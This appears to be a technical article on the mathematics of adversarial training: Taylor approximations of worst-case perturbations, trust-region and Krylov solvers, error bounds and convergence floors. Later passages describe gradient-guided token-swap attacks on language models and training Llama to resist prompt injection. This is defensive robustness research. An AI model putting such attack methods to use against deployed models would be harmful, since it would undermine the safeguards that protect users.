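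There are two ways to compute the weight gradient once a perturbation δ̂ has been found. FGSM training, like PGD training, differentiates the true loss at x + δ̂ with δ̂ held fixed. The alternative is to differentiate the maximum of the approximation, ℓ(x) + ε‖g‖\*. This amounts to ordinary training with a penalty on the size of the input gradient, and it requires mixed second derivatives in the weights and the input. The order-one algorithm of Ostrovskii and colleagues uses these mixed derivatives only when L_θx is at least about √(L_θθ L_xx), and otherwise uses the simpler method.

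### PGD as repeated linearisation

A linear approximation centred on the clean input can fail before it reaches the edge of the budget. Suppose the loss is δ − 5δ² and the budget is 0.3. The slope at 0 is 1, so FGSM jumps to δ = 0.3 and predicts an increase of 0.3. In fact the loss falls by 0.15. Two steps of 0.05, with a fresh gradient before the second, reach the true maximum at δ = 0.1, where the loss is 0.05. The slope there is zero, so further steps change nothing. (With steps of 0.04, the search would end up alternating between 0.08 and 0.12.)

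PGD applies this idea in many dimensions, linearising the loss at the current point in each step. For an ℓ∞ budget, it adds α·sign(g), where g is the gradient, and clips the result to the budget. This exactly maximises the linear function over the part of the box of half-width α around the current point that lies within the budget. For an ℓ2 budget, PGD takes a step of length α along the gradient and, if this leaves the budget ball, projects back to its surface. The resulting point is easy to compute, but it generally does not maximise the linear function over the overlap between the budget ball and the ball of radius α around the current point.

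Mądry and colleagues found signs that the centre of the approximation needs to move away from the clean image. Some of the harmful perturbations they found had a negative inner product with the gradient at the clean image, so a linear approximation centred there would predict that they lower the loss. The overall correlation with that gradient also weakened as the perturbations grew. However, the loss usually levelled off after a few PGD steps, so moving the centre need not add much computation.

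### Order two: a quadratic in a ball

Including curvature gives the problem

maximise q(δ) = g·δ + ½ δᵀHδ over ‖δ‖₂ ≤ ε.

Optimisation researchers call this the trust-region subproblem, because many general-purpose optimisers solve it at every step. If H has a positive eigenvalue, q is not concave and can have several local maxima. In Mądry and colleagues' experiments, the loss was convex along straight lines between the local maxima that PGD found, which suggests that positive curvature is common within the budget.

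Even so, there is a simple test for the global maximum. Carmon and Duchi (2018), in *Analysis of Krylov Subspace Solutions of Regularized Nonconvex Quadratic Problems*, state it for minimisation. With the signs reversed, a perturbation δ in the ball is a global maximiser exactly when some number λ ≥ 0 satisfies three conditions:

- (λI − H)δ = g,
- λ ≥ h_max, the largest eigenvalue of H,
- λ(ε − ‖δ‖₂) = 0.

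The first condition is equivalent to g + Hδ = λδ. The gradient of q then points straight out of the ball, so a small move along the surface does not increase q to first order. The second condition excludes local maxima that are lower than the global maximum. The third condition requires λ to be zero if δ lies strictly inside the ball.

For example, if g = (3, −4) and ε = 0.1 as before, and the loss bends upward in the first direction only, with curvature 200, then q = 3δ₁ − 4δ₂ + 100δ₁². The linear method's perturbation, (0.06, −0.08), gives q = 0.86. Gradient ascent from near (−0.1, 0) converges to a local maximum at about (−0.097, −0.024), where q ≈ 0.75. The first and third conditions hold there with λ ≈ 169, but this is less than h_max = 200, so the point fails the test. The point (0.098, −0.017) passes with λ ≈ 230 and is the global maximum, with q ≈ 1.33.

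To see why the test works, take any λ that satisfies the conditions and define

Q(δ) = q(δ) + (λ/2)(ε² − ‖δ‖₂²).

The added term is never negative inside the ball, so Q is at least as large as q there. Q is also concave, because subtracting λ from every eigenvalue of H leaves none positive. The first condition makes δ a maximiser of Q, and the third makes Q and q equal at δ, so no point in the ball has a larger value of q than δ. Maximising q, a non-concave problem in 3,072 dimensions, therefore reduces to finding the single number λ. As λ rises above h_max, the length of (λI − H)⁻¹g falls steadily, so one can adjust λ until the length equals ε.

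### Krylov subspaces and Hessian-vector products

Solving for δ directly would require every entry of the Hessian H. A method that uses only products of H with chosen vectors takes less computation. The product Hv is the rate at which the input gradient changes as the input moves in the direction v. One can approximate it by taking a second gradient at x + sv for a small s, subtracting g and dividing by s. Automatic differentiation gives the exact product with a small multiple of the computation needed for a gradient.

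These products generate the Krylov subspace of order t, which consists of all combinations of g, Hg, H²g, …, Hᵗ⁻¹g. Searching only within this subspace reduces the problem from thousands of dimensions to t. Ostrovskii and colleagues give a procedure that also includes a random direction r:

1. Compute g and draw r.
2. Multiply both by H repeatedly, t − 1 times each. Turn the resulting 2t vectors into perpendicular unit vectors, and make them the columns of a matrix Q.
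3. Form the small matrix H̃ = QᵀHQ and the short vector g̃ = Qᵀg.
4. If H̃ has only negative eigenvalues and z = −H̃⁻¹g̃ is no longer than ε, keep this z. Otherwise look for a λ, above both zero and the largest eigenvalue of H̃, at which z = (λI − H̃)⁻¹g̃ has length ε.
5. Return δ̂ = Qz.

With t = 20, H̃ has only 40 rows and columns. In practice, the Lanczos method builds Q step by step and keeps all nonzero entries of H̃ within two places of the diagonal, so step 4 takes very little compute.

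Carmon and Duchi prove bounds on how quickly the shortfall in q shrinks when the search uses only g. One bound is

36 · exp(−4t/√κ) times the total gain q(δ\*) − q(0), where κ = (λ − h_min)/(λ − h_max)

and h_min is the smallest eigenvalue of H. If κ = 100, twenty products bring the shortfall below about 1.2% of the gain, and thirty bring it below about 0.02%. A smaller budget helps, because it raises λ and so brings κ closer to 1. In the two-dimensional example, reducing ε from 0.1 to 0.01 lowers κ from about 7.6 to 1.5. Another bound shrinks only as 1/t² but does not depend on κ. Carmon and Duchi also ran the method on 5,000 random problems with a million variables each, in which a cubic penalty replaced the ball. About 20 products were enough for roughly 10% accuracy on even the worst-conditioned problems, and 100 products for better than 1%.

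The random direction r guards against the "hard case" in optimisation, in which g is perpendicular to the direction of greatest curvature. Suppose g = (1, 0), ε = 0.1, and the Hessian H has curvature 0 in the first direction and 20 in the second. Every product of g with H is zero, so the search never leaves the first axis and returns (0.1, 0), with q = 0.1. The true maximum is 0.125, at (0.05, ±0.087). A random r almost certainly has some component along the second axis, which is enough for the search to find this maximum. But including r uses half of the products, so the search takes nearly twice as long on easy problems. Carmon and Duchi also consider adding a little noise to g, which avoids the doubling but leaves a small permanent error.

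In *Extended-Krylov-subspace methods for trust-region and norm-regularization subproblems*, Al Daas and Gould (2025) use a single matrix factorisation to build a small subspace that effectively contains the solutions for different radii. This could be useful for comparing many budgets on one picture, but factorising the Hessian usually requires forming it first.

ReLU classifiers are a special case. Away from the kinks, their class scores are linear in the input, so all the curvature comes from the cross-entropy, and

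H = Jᵀ(diag(p) − ppᵀ)J,

where the rows of J are the input gradients of the ten class scores and p contains the ten probabilities. This matrix has no negative eigenvalues and at most nine positive ones. Since g lies in the space that their eigenvectors span, nine products are enough for an exact solution outside the hard case. Unfortunately, H contains no information about kinks a short distance away. The quadratic approximation can therefore be poor even though it is easy to maximise. Taking the difference of two gradients some distance apart captures the jumps at the kinks between them, but the result is then no longer the Hessian at x.

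### Boxes and cubic terms

The argument for the ball uses a single constraint on the length of δ. An ℓ∞ box constrains each of the 3,072 entries separately, and maximising a general quadratic over the box is NP-hard.

Maximising a general quadratic over a box is NP-hard, because Max-Cut can be written in this form. Max-Cut is the NP-hard problem of dividing the vertices of a graph into two groups so that as many edges as possible join vertices in different groups. Each vertex gets a variable δⱼ between −1 and 1, and the objective is to maximise the sum of −δᵢδⱼ over all the edges. The sum is linear in each δⱼ when the others are fixed, so each δⱼ can be moved to −1 or 1 without lowering the sum, and some corner of the box is therefore a maximiser. At a corner, the signs divide the vertices into two groups, and each edge contributes +1 if it joins different groups and −1 otherwise. Finding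 the maximum therefore solves Max-Cut. Shrinking the box to a budget of ε multiplies every value by ε², which leaves the problem just as hard.

For a triangle, the best division cuts two of the three edges, so the maximum over the box is 1. The smallest ball containing the box has radius √3, and the maximum over this ball is 1.5, which would correspond to cutting 2.25 edges. The ball gives a valid upper bound, but its maximiser can lie outside the box. Ostrovskii and colleagues cite a result that, unless P = NP, no efficient method can approximate the maximum over a box to any desired relative accuracy, and similar results for the ℓ1 ball. They therefore restrict their order-two training algorithm to Euclidean balls. Even with an ℓ2 budget, the set of allowed perturbations is no longer a ball if the limits on pixel values exclude part of it.

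Some attacks use the quadratic approximation anyway. *TEAM* (Qian, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) approximates a class score or probability, rather than the loss, by a quadratic and solves the resulting problem through its Lagrange dual, which is always convex. The dual is exact when the only constraint is a Euclidean ball, but the formulation also includes the pixel limits and allows other norms, and the dual may then give only a bound. The paper reports success rates of up to 100% on MNIST and CIFAR-10, but a perturbation can cause a misclassification without maximising the quadratic.

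With a cubic term, maximising the approximation is hard even over the Euclidean ball. Ostrovskii and colleagues stop at order two for this reason, citing a proof by Yurii Nesterov. For example, suppose a graph has one variable uᵢ per vertex and one variable vᵢⱼ per edge, and we want to maximise the sum of vᵢⱼuᵢuⱼ over the edges. For fixed u, the best v is proportional to the products uᵢuⱼ, which leaves the sum of uᵢ²uⱼ² to maximise. By a theorem of Motzkin and Straus, the maximum of this sum for u of length 1 is ½(1 − 1/ω), where ω is the size of the largest group of vertices that are all joined to one another. Computing ω is NP-hard. The table of third derivatives would also be large, with about 29 billion entries for a CIFAR-10 photograph.

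### When the gradient is zero: virtual adversarial training

In some problems the linear term vanishes, so the quadratic term is the lowest-order term that gives any information. In *Virtual Adversarial Training*, Miyato, Maeda and colleagues (2017) look for the perturbation that most changes the classifier's probabilities. They maximise a divergence V(δ) between the probabilities at x and those at x + δ. A common choice is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the sum over classes of p log(p/p′), where p is the clean probability and p′ the perturbed one. Because V(δ) does not depend on the correct label, the method can also train on unlabelled pictures.

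The divergence is zero at δ = 0 and never negative, so the clean input is a minimum of V. The gradient there is zero, which gives FGSM no direction to follow. The quadratic approximation is V(δ) ≈ ½ δᵀHδ, where H is now the Hessian of V at δ = 0. Over an ℓ2 ball, it reaches its maximum of ½ε²h_max at δ = ±εu, where u is the unit eigenvector belonging to h_max. *Small Data Challenges in Big Data Era* (2019), a survey of learning with few labels, presents this eigenvector as a closed-form solution. It is a solution only for the quadratic approximation, and one still has to compute it.

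Power iteration does so by multiplying a random vector by H over and over:

```
d ← random unit vector
repeat K times:
    r ← ∇V(s·d) / s          (s is a small number, so r ≈ H d)
    d ← r / ‖r‖
δ ← ε · d
```

The gradient of V at zero is zero, so each product needs only one new gradient and no second-derivative code. Each multiplication stretches d most along the direction of greatest curvature. If the eigenvalues are 4 and 1 and d starts halfway between the two eigenvectors, one iteration reaches 96% of the maximum and two reach 99.7%.

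For the Kullback–Leibler divergence, H is again Jᵀ(diag(p) − ppᵀ)J, and here the formula holds for any smooth network. With ten classes, H has at most nine nonzero eigenvalues, so the first multiplication removes every component of d outside a nine-dimensional space. This helps keep the number of iterations small, even though a random vector in 3,072 dimensions starts out almost perpendicular to u. Miyato and colleagues need at most two pairs of forward and backward passes to approximate the weight gradient of the divergence term, and report that their method takes no more than three times the computation of ordinary training.

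The quadratic approximation has the same value at +εu and −εu, so it cannot show which is worse. The starting vector determines which one power iteration returns. The training objective also differs from the robust loss φ. It adds the average divergence to the ordinary loss on labelled pictures, and so penalises changes in the prediction even when the prediction is wrong. Miyato and colleagues mainly aimed to improve accuracy on clean test data, especially with few labels.

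### Costs compared

The table counts the work needed to find one perturbation, excluding the weight update. "Products" are Hessian-vector products. Computing each one from differences of gradients takes about one extra gradient evaluation.

| Method | Norms | Gradient evaluations | Derivatives in the input |
|---|---|---|---|
| One linear step (FGSM and its ℓ2 and ℓ1 counterparts) | ℓ2, ℓ∞, ℓ1 | 1 | First |
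| PGD with K steps | Any with an easy projection | K | First |
| Quadratic, Krylov subspace of order t | ℓ2 | 1, plus t products (2t with a random direction) | Second, through products only |
| Quadratic, full Hessian | ℓ2 | 1, plus about 3,072 products for a CIFAR-10 photograph, then factorisation | Second, in full |
| Virtual adversarial perturbation, K power iterations | ℓ2 | K | First, by differences |
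| Cubic | No efficient method in general | – | Third |

A Krylov search with t = 20 and a random direction takes about 41 gradient evaluations, compared with ten for PGD-10 and one for FGSM. It comes close to the global maximum of the quadratic, but it does not handle the ℓ∞ budgets used in most work on image classifiers.

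## How the budget limits the Taylor error

A Taylor approximation is exact at its centre and can get worse with distance from it. Let r be the largest Euclidean distance from the centre to an allowed perturbation. If the derivatives of the loss change at a limited rate, r limits the error everywhere in the budget. It therefore also limits how far the loss can fall short of its maximum when one maximises the approximation instead.

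### The remainder bound

Start with order one, and move away from the clean input in a straight line. At the start, the loss and its approximation have the same slope along the line. After a distance s the two slopes can differ by at most L_xx s, because L_xx limits how fast the input gradient changes. The error in the loss is the accumulated error in the slope, so at distance r it is at most

∫₀ʳ L_xx s ds = L_xx r²/2.

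At order two, the curvature along the line can be wrong by at most ρ₂s. The slope can then be wrong by ρ₂s²/2, and the loss by ρ₂r³/6. Each further order adds one more integration, which gives the general bound on the remainder:

|ℓ(x + δ) − (approximation of order k)| ≤ ρ_k rᵏ⁺¹/(k + 1)!.

Ostrovskii and colleagues state this bound with the diameter D in place of r, because they let the centre of the Taylor expansion lie anywhere in the allowed set. If the allowed set is a ball and the expansion is centred at its middle, r is D/2, which makes the bound four times smaller at order one and eight times smaller at order two.

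A higher order guarantees a smaller error only close to the centre. The order-two bound is below the order-one bound when r < 3L_xx/ρ₂, but farther out the extra term can increase the error. For example, the quadratic approximation of the loss 1 − cos δ at zero is δ²/2, which is 8 at δ = 4, where the loss is 1.65. The linear approximation, which is 0 everywhere, is closer.

### From remainder to value gap

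Write q for the approximation and E for the bound on its error. Let δ̂ maximise q, and let δ* maximise the true loss. Then

ℓ(δ̂) ≥ q(δ̂) − E ≥ q(δ*) − E ≥ ℓ(δ*) − 2E.

The first and third steps use the remainder bound, and the second holds because δ̂ maximises q. The value gap η, which convergence bounds for training use, is therefore at most 2E. If the solver stops short of the maximum of q, as a Krylov search may, the shortfall in q adds to this bound.

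The predicted maximum q(δ̂) is a better estimate of the robust loss than this suggests, since it differs from φ(θ) by at most E. q(δ̂) + E is also an upper bound on φ(θ), whereas the loss at a perturbation found by PGD is only a lower bound. However, computing E requires a valid ρ_k.

At order one, 2E equals L_xx r², and the gap between the true maximum loss and the loss the linear method reaches can come arbitrarily close to this limit. An example is the loss 0.01δ₁ − 10δ₁² + 10δ₂² on a disc of radius 0.1, where L_xx is 20. The gradient at the centre is (0.01, 0), so the linear method picks (0.1, 0), where the loss is −0.099. The true maximum is 0.100, so the gap is 0.199, just below L_xx r² = 0.2. The perturbation found is worse than no perturbation, which gives a loss of 0.

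With an ℓ2 budget, the linear method predicts a gain of r‖g‖₂. Dividing the bound on the gap by this gain gives a relative error of at most

L_xx r/‖g‖₂.

Halving the budget halves this ratio, which is 200 in the example, but no fixed budget keeps it small where the gradient vanishes. *Interpreting Robust Optimization via Adversarial Influence Functions* (Deng, Dwork and colleagues, 2020) derives a formula for how the optimal weights shift as the budget grows from zero. The formula requires a non-zero input gradient at every training example. Where the gradient is zero, the worst-case increase in loss is proportional to r² or a higher power, rather than r.

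A large remainder doesn't have to produce a value gap, because the approximation only has to rank perturbations correctly. Suppose a linear classifier with logistic loss has a margin of 5 on an image, and the worst-case perturbation reduces it to 0. The loss rises from 0.007 to 0.693, but the linear approximation gives only 0.040 for the perturbed loss. The value gap is still zero, because the linear method picks the exact maximiser.

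### When the best direction turns

The earlier hard case shows how the ranking goes wrong as the budget grows. The loss is f(δ) = δ₁ + 10δ₂² on a disc of radius r, with gradient (1, 0) at the centre and L_xx = 20. The linear method always picks (r, 0). On the edge of the disc, δ₂² = r² − δ₁², so the loss is δ₁ + 10r² − 10δ₁², which is highest at δ₁ = 0.05 if r ≥ 0.05.

| r | Loss at the linear choice | True maximum | Maximiser | Value gap | Bound 20r² |
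|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.050 | 0.050 | (0.05, 0) | 0 | 0.05 |
| 0.1 | 0.100 | 0.125 | (0.05, ±0.087) | 0.025 | 0.20 |
| 0.2 | 0.200 | 0.425 | (0.05, ±0.194) | 0.225 | 0.80 |

Rotating the linear choice by a small angle a shrinks the first coordinate by about ra²/2, which lowers the loss by the same amount. It also increases the second coordinate to about ra, which adds 10r²a² to the loss. The rotation therefore raises the loss overall when 10r² > r/2, so the best direction turns at r = 0.05. The slope's contribution grows in proportion to r and the curvature's in proportion to r², so the curvature changes the best direction once the disc is large enough.

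Beyond that radius, the value gap is 10(r − 0.05)², which starts very small, while the maximiser moves quickly. At r = 0.051 the gap is only 0.00001, but the best direction has already turned by 11 degrees. At r = 0.2 it has turned by 76 degrees.

The bound is eight times the actual gap at r = 0.1 and 3.6 times the gap at r = 0.2. Half of the bound is unnecessary in this example. The loss has no curvature along the first axis, so the approximation is exact at (r, 0), and only the error at the true maximiser, which is at most 10r², contributes to the gap.

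### Small per pixel, large in total

The r in these bounds is a Euclidean distance, which can be large even when the perturbation is nearly invisible. For a CIFAR-10 photograph with a budget of 8/255, the corners of the ℓ∞ box are about 1.74 from the centre, 55 times the change in any single value. In the order-one bound L_xx r², r² is therefore 3.02, whereas the square of the change in a single value is only 0.001. For the standard ℓ2 budget of 0.5, r² is 0.25, about a twelfth as large as for the ℓ∞ budget.

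The same budget per value allows a larger Euclidean distance in a picture with more values. An ImageNet picture of 224 × 224 pixels has 150,528 values, so a budget of 4/255 allows a distance of up to 6.1. This is 3.5 times the distance allowed on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255, although each value can change only half as much.

The predicted gain also grows with the number of values, which offsets part of this. Under an ℓ∞ budget the gain is ε‖g‖₁. If all entries of the gradient have the same size, this equals r‖g‖₂, and the relative error is again at most L_xx r/‖g‖₂. If only one entry of the gradient is nonzero, the gain is only ε‖g‖₂, and the bound on the relative error is 55 times larger.

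The bound also assumes that the loss curves as sharply as possible along the whole perturbation. For a corner of the box with random signs, the quadratic term ½δᵀHδ averages ½r² times the mean eigenvalue of the Hessian. For a ReLU classifier with ten classes, at most nine of the 3,072 eigenvalues are non-zero away from the kinks, so the mean is at most 0.3% of the largest, and the quadratic term is negligible for most perturbations in the box. However, maximising the loss tends to select perturbations along the directions in which the loss curves upward.

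### What fails for ReLU networks

The input gradient of a ReLU network jumps at the kinks, so the order-one bound is infinite. A weaker bound holds if the slope of the loss never exceeds ρ₀. The gradient can then change by at most 2ρ₀, so the linear approximation is off by at most 2ρ₀r. Both this bound and the predicted gain shrink in proportion to r, so a smaller budget no longer guarantees a smaller relative error.

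Let the loss be δ₁ + 3 max(0, δ₂ − 0.001). On a disc of radius 0.001, the linear approximation at the origin is exact. On a disc of radius 0.1, the perturbation that maximises the linear approximation gives a loss of 0.1, but the true maximum is about 0.313. For any picture that doesn't lie exactly on a kink, a small enough budget avoids all kinks, but how small it must be depends on the distance to the nearest kink, which can be arbitrarily small.

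Some analyses repair the smoothness assumption by adding a constant for the jumps. *On the Loss Landscape of Adversarial Training* does this for the weight gradient, as does *Fast Adversarial Training against Sparse Attacks Requires Loss Smoothing* (2025). The corresponding assumption for the input gradient is

‖∇ₓℓ(x) − ∇ₓℓ(x′)‖ ≤ L‖x − x′‖ + C.

Integrating as before bounds the remainder by Lr²/2 + Cr and the value gap by Lr² + 2Cr. The relative error is then at most (Lr + 2C)/‖g‖₂, where the term 2C/‖g‖₂ does not shrink with the budget. Whether a small budget helps therefore depends on the size of C.

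In a wide network C can be small, because each ReLU contributes only a small part of the output. For example, the average of n ReLUs with evenly spaced kinks, (1/n) Σᵢ max(0, δ − i/n) for δ between 0 and 1, has a slope that rises by 1/n at each kink. Two points a distance s apart have at most ns + 1 kinks between them, so the slope changes by at most s + 1/n, and the assumption holds with L = 1 and C = 1/n. The curvature is zero or undefined at every point, but over distances much longer than 1/n the slope rises at an average rate close to 1.

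*Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks* (2021) proves an inequality of this kind for deep networks with random weights. The inequality holds with high probability in a fairly large ball around the input, and its additive term shrinks as the layers get wider. *A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks* (2021) uses near-linearity to show that, for an input x with d values, one gradient step of length about ‖x‖/√d is enough to flip the sign of the output. For a CIFAR-10 image, that is about 1/55 of ‖x‖. Neither theorem covers trained weights, and training could line up many kinks close to the training images.

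Replacing ReLU with a smooth activation function restores a finite L_xx. *Smooth Adversarial Training* (2020) uses parametric softplus, (1/a) log(1 + exp(az)), with a = 10. This function exceeds ReLU by at most 0.07, and its second derivative is at most a/4 = 2.5. A larger a would follow ReLU more closely but raise the maximum curvature. In the paper's diagnostic experiments, softplus replaces ReLU only in the backward pass, and the predictions still come from the ReLU network. The attack then uses smoother gradients, but the remainder bound still does not apply because the loss still has kinks.

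*Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization* (Qin, Martens and colleagues, 2019) uses ordinary softplus (a = 1) throughout the network, because its training method penalises the gap between the loss and its linear approximation and needs a smooth loss. The ELU that Sinha and colleagues recommend is smooth enough for order one but not for order two, because its second derivative jumps from 1 to 0 at zero, which makes ρ₂ infinite.

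The weight gradient has the same problem. *Why Smooth Stability Assumptions Fail for ReLU Learning* (2025) shows by counterexample that no uniform L_θθ exists even for shallow ReLU networks with smooth loss functions.

### Text: a step that cannot shrink

A language model takes text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and converts each token into a vector called its embedding. The loss is differentiable in the embeddings, so replacing token t with token t′ changes it by approximately

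∇ₑℓ · (e_t′ − e_t).

One backward pass gives the gradient, and multiplying the gradient by the embedding table scores every possible replacement token. But the distance between two embeddings is fixed. *Visualizing token importance for black-box language models* (2025) points out that the smallest possible change is a jump to the nearest neighbouring token. The r in the remainder bound is therefore at least the length of this jump, and a smaller budget allows no replacement.

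*GlitchMiner* (Wu, Gao and colleagues, 2024) attributes the errors of gradient-guided token search to this distance. Its method searches for tokens that a model cannot repeat on request, and applies the first-order estimate only to the 32 nearest neighbours of the current token. Enlarging the neighbourhood generally reduced the number of such tokens among the first 1,000 candidates. This evidence is indirect, because the neighbourhood also affects how the search moves through the vocabulary.

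Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins (2026), in *ADAPT*, tested how well the estimates rank token swaps. Their objective was how strongly a prompt activates a chosen feature inside Gemma 2 2B, a small language model. For 50 features, they sampled swaps from the 1,024 tokens with the best estimates and computed the true effect of each swap. The swaps that helped were spread almost evenly over the ranks, so a better rank hardly raised the chance of an improvement, but the largest improvements clustered near the top. When they sampled swaps from the model's own predictions instead, many of the swaps that helped ranked near the bottom.

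A ranking this noisy can still produce a useful shortlist. The attack in *How Perturbations Propagate* (2026) selects the 50 tokens with the largest estimated increase in loss and runs the model on each. It then keeps the one with the highest true loss, or the original token if no replacement raises the loss.

Interpretability research has measured the Taylor error more precisely. Attribution patching estimates how a model's output would change if one internal component, such as an attention head, took the value it has on a prompt with a word swapped. The estimate is a first-order expansion in the component's activation, and the swapped word determines the length of the step. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) compared such estimates with exact computations for 14 model-task combinations, with models of up to 9 billion parameters. For the five components with the largest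 true effects, the average error was between 7% and 69% of the range of true effects.

Adding the quadratic term reduced the error in 13 of the 14 cases. It raised the error from 22% to 47% in the other case, the 410-million-parameter Pythia model on a task with swapped names, because the step was too long for a quadratic approximation. Splitting the step into five parts, with a new expansion at the start of each, reduced the error to 18%. If a step of length r is split into K equal parts, each remainder is at most ρ₂(r/K)³/6, so the total is at most ρ₂r³/(6K²).

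Zhang and Wang also tested the order-two remainder bound, estimating ρ₂ from the Hessian at three points along the step. The bound held in 82% of cases for GPT-2 and 95% for Gemma 2 2B. The median ratio of the bound to the actual error was 3.4 for GPT-2 and 7.6 for Gemma 2 2B. The bound can fail because three points can miss the place where the Hessian changes fastest.

The errors vary widely between components and models. In *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (2026), four components of GPT-2 account for 80% of the total error. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) finds no significant correlation between estimated and true effects in one robot-control model (r = 0.089). All these figures concern internal activations, so they don't measure the error for attacks that swap input tokens.

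### Continuous perturbations of embeddings

Adversarial training can avoid the fixed jumps by moving the embeddings continuously within a small ball, so that the remainder bound applies as it does to pixels. Elimadi (2026), in *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way*, trained GPT-2 Small this way, using ten PGD steps and a per-token radius of 5% to 10% of the average embedding length. The total distance grows with the square root of the number of tokens, as it does with pixels, so a radius of 10% allows a total distance of 3.2 average embedding lengths over 1,024 tokens.

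In an otherwise identical model without adversarial training, the ten-step attack raised the loss by 1.642 nats. The single-step attack raised it by 0.907 nats less, so one linearisation missed more than half of the increase. After training at the largest radius, with equal weight on clean and perturbed text, the ten-step attack raised the loss by 0.362 nats, and the losses under the two attacks differed by 0.041 nats. One step was then nearly as effective as ten, although neither attack gives an upper bound on the worst-case loss.

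When the radius is smaller than the distance to the nearest token, the ball contains no other token, so a small value gap inside it does not establish robustness to real text. Fu and Wang (2026), in *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory*, offer an explanation for why training in embedding space can still help against token-level attacks. For simplified linear transformers on regression tasks, they prove a bound on the robust error that falls as the radius grows. This result supports using a large radius, but a Taylor approximation is more accurate when the radius is small.

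In one experiment, *SecPO* (2026) found continuous attacks no better than a fixed set of written attacks for training Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to resist prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that the model processes. Each training example received ten adjustable embeddings, which the attack optimised for five or ten steps to make the model follow the injected instruction. The result held for all six configurations, and the remaining experiments used text attacks.

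## Convergence bounds when the inner problem is strongly concave

The remainder bounds limit the value gap η, but training follows the weight gradient, which can have the wrong sign even when η is tiny, as it did for the loss 1 + θδ. If the loss is strongly concave in the perturbation, a small enough value gap guarantees a small gradient error. Tracking this error through training gives a bound on how close the weights get to a stationary point of the robust loss.

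### Danskin's theorem with a unique maximiser

Suppose that the set of allowed perturbations is closed and bounded, that the loss and its weight gradient are continuous, and that at the weights θ a single perturbation δ* attains the maximum. Under Danskin's theorem, the robust loss φ is then differentiable at θ, and

∇φ(θ) = ∇θℓ(θ, δ*).

The formula treats δ* as a constant, although the worst-case perturbation usually moves when the weights change. To see why the movement doesn't matter, take nearby weights θ′ with a maximiser δ′. Since δ* is also allowed at θ′, and δ′ at θ,

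ℓ(θ′, δ*) − ℓ(θ, δ*) ≤ φ(θ′) − φ(θ) ≤ ℓ(θ′, δ′) − ℓ(θ, δ′).

The perturbation is fixed in each of the outer expressions, so to first order they equal the weight gradients at δ* and δ′ times the change in the weights. As θ′ approaches θ, δ′ must approach δ*, because the maximiser is unique. The two gradients then agree, and φ has the same gradient. With several maximisers, δ′ could approach a different one, and the argument would fail.

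We can check this with the earlier toy loss 2 + θ⁴ − 2θ² + θδ − δ². Its maximiser is δ* = θ/2, so φ(θ) = 2 + θ⁴ − 1.75θ², with derivative 4θ³ − 3.5θ. The weight gradient with δ fixed is 4θ³ − 4θ + δ, and substituting δ = θ/2 gives the same result.

Sinha and colleagues prove the theorem for losses that are strongly concave in the perturbation, which guarantees a unique maximiser. They also bound how fast the maximiser moves. If the weights change by a distance s, δ* moves by at most L_θx s/m. The gradient of φ therefore changes by at most L_φ s, where

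L_φ = L_θθ + L_θx²/m.

The first term is the direct effect of the weights, and the second comes from the movement of the perturbation. In the toy example, L_θx = 1 and m = 2, so the second term is 1/2. This equals the difference between the second derivative of φ, 12θ² − 3.5, and that of the loss with δ fixed, 12θ² − 4.

### From the inner error to the gradient error

Wang and colleagues measure the error of a perturbation δ̂ by its first-order gap, which they call FOSC:

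max over allowed δ of ∇ₓℓ(θ, δ̂)·(δ − δ̂).

This is the largest gain that a linear approximation centred on δ̂ predicts anywhere in the budget. A concave function never rises above its tangents, so the value gap is at most the first-order gap. Suppose the first-order gap is at most η, and let d be the distance between δ̂ and δ*. Applying the definition of strong concavity at each of the two points gives

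1. ℓ(δ*) ≤ ℓ(δ̂) + η − (m/2)d²,
2. ℓ(δ̂) ≤ ℓ(δ*) − (m/2)d².

The second line has no gradient term because no allowed direction leads uphill from the maximiser. Adding the lines gives md² ≤ η, so

d ≤ √(η/m), and the gradient error is at most L_θx √(η/m).

If only the value gap is known to be at most η, the second line alone gives the slightly weaker bound d ≤ √(2η/m).

With L_θx = 2, m = 1 and η = 0.01, the perturbation found is within 0.1 of the maximiser and the gradient error is at most 0.2. This bound scales with the square root of the first-order gap, so making it ten times smaller requires a gap a hundred times smaller. For a batch of images, the error in the average gradient is at most the average of the individual errors, so one image whose inner problem is solved badly in a batch of 128 adds at most 1/128 of its own error.

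### From the gradient error to a floor

Let φ̄ be the average of φ over the training pictures. Each update changes the weights from θ to θ − βĝ, where ĝ is the weight gradient at the perturbations found, averaged over a random batch. This estimate differs from ∇φ̄ because the batch is a random sample, which adds noise of variance at most σ², and because the perturbations are inexact, which adds an error of length at most B = L_θx √(η/m).

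Because the gradient of φ̄ changes at a rate of at most L_φ,

φ̄(θ − βĝ) ≤ φ̄(θ) − β ∇φ̄·ĝ + (L_φ β²/2)‖ĝ‖².

Averaging over the choice of batch, and assuming a learning rate β of at most 1/L_φ, one finds that the expected fall in φ̄ is at least

(β/2)‖∇φ̄‖² − L_φ β²σ² − (β/2)(1 + L_φ β)B².

The first term is the progress of an ideal update, and the others are the losses from sampling noise and from the inner error. Over T updates the total fall cannot exceed Δ, the difference between the initial value of φ̄ and its minimum. Adding up the updates and dividing by βT/2 bounds the average of ‖∇φ̄‖² over training by

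2Δ/(βT) + 2L_φ βσ² + (1 + L_φ β)B².

With the learning rate in Wang and colleagues' proof, β = √(Δ/(T L_φ σ²)), the first two terms add up to 4σ√(L_φ Δ/T). This sum shrinks as 1/√T, but the last term never falls below B² = L_θx²η/m. Sampling noise averages to zero over many batches, so its effect is proportional to β² and a small learning rate suppresses it. The inner error can push the weights in the same direction at every update, so its effect is proportional to β. Progress is also proportional to β, so a smaller learning rate does not reduce the error's effect relative to it.

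To continue the example, let L_θθ = 1, σ = 1 and Δ = 2, which makes L_φ = 5.

| Updates T | Shrinking part | Floor | Bound on the average of ‖∇φ̄‖² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25,000 | 0.080 | 0.041 | 0.121 |
| 100,000 | 0.040 | 0.040 | 0.080 |
| 10,000,000 | 0.004 | 0.040 | 0.044 |

With batches of 128, 25,000 updates are about 64 passes through CIFAR-10. The bound applies to the average over all updates, so the weights at some point in training must satisfy it, but the final weights may not.

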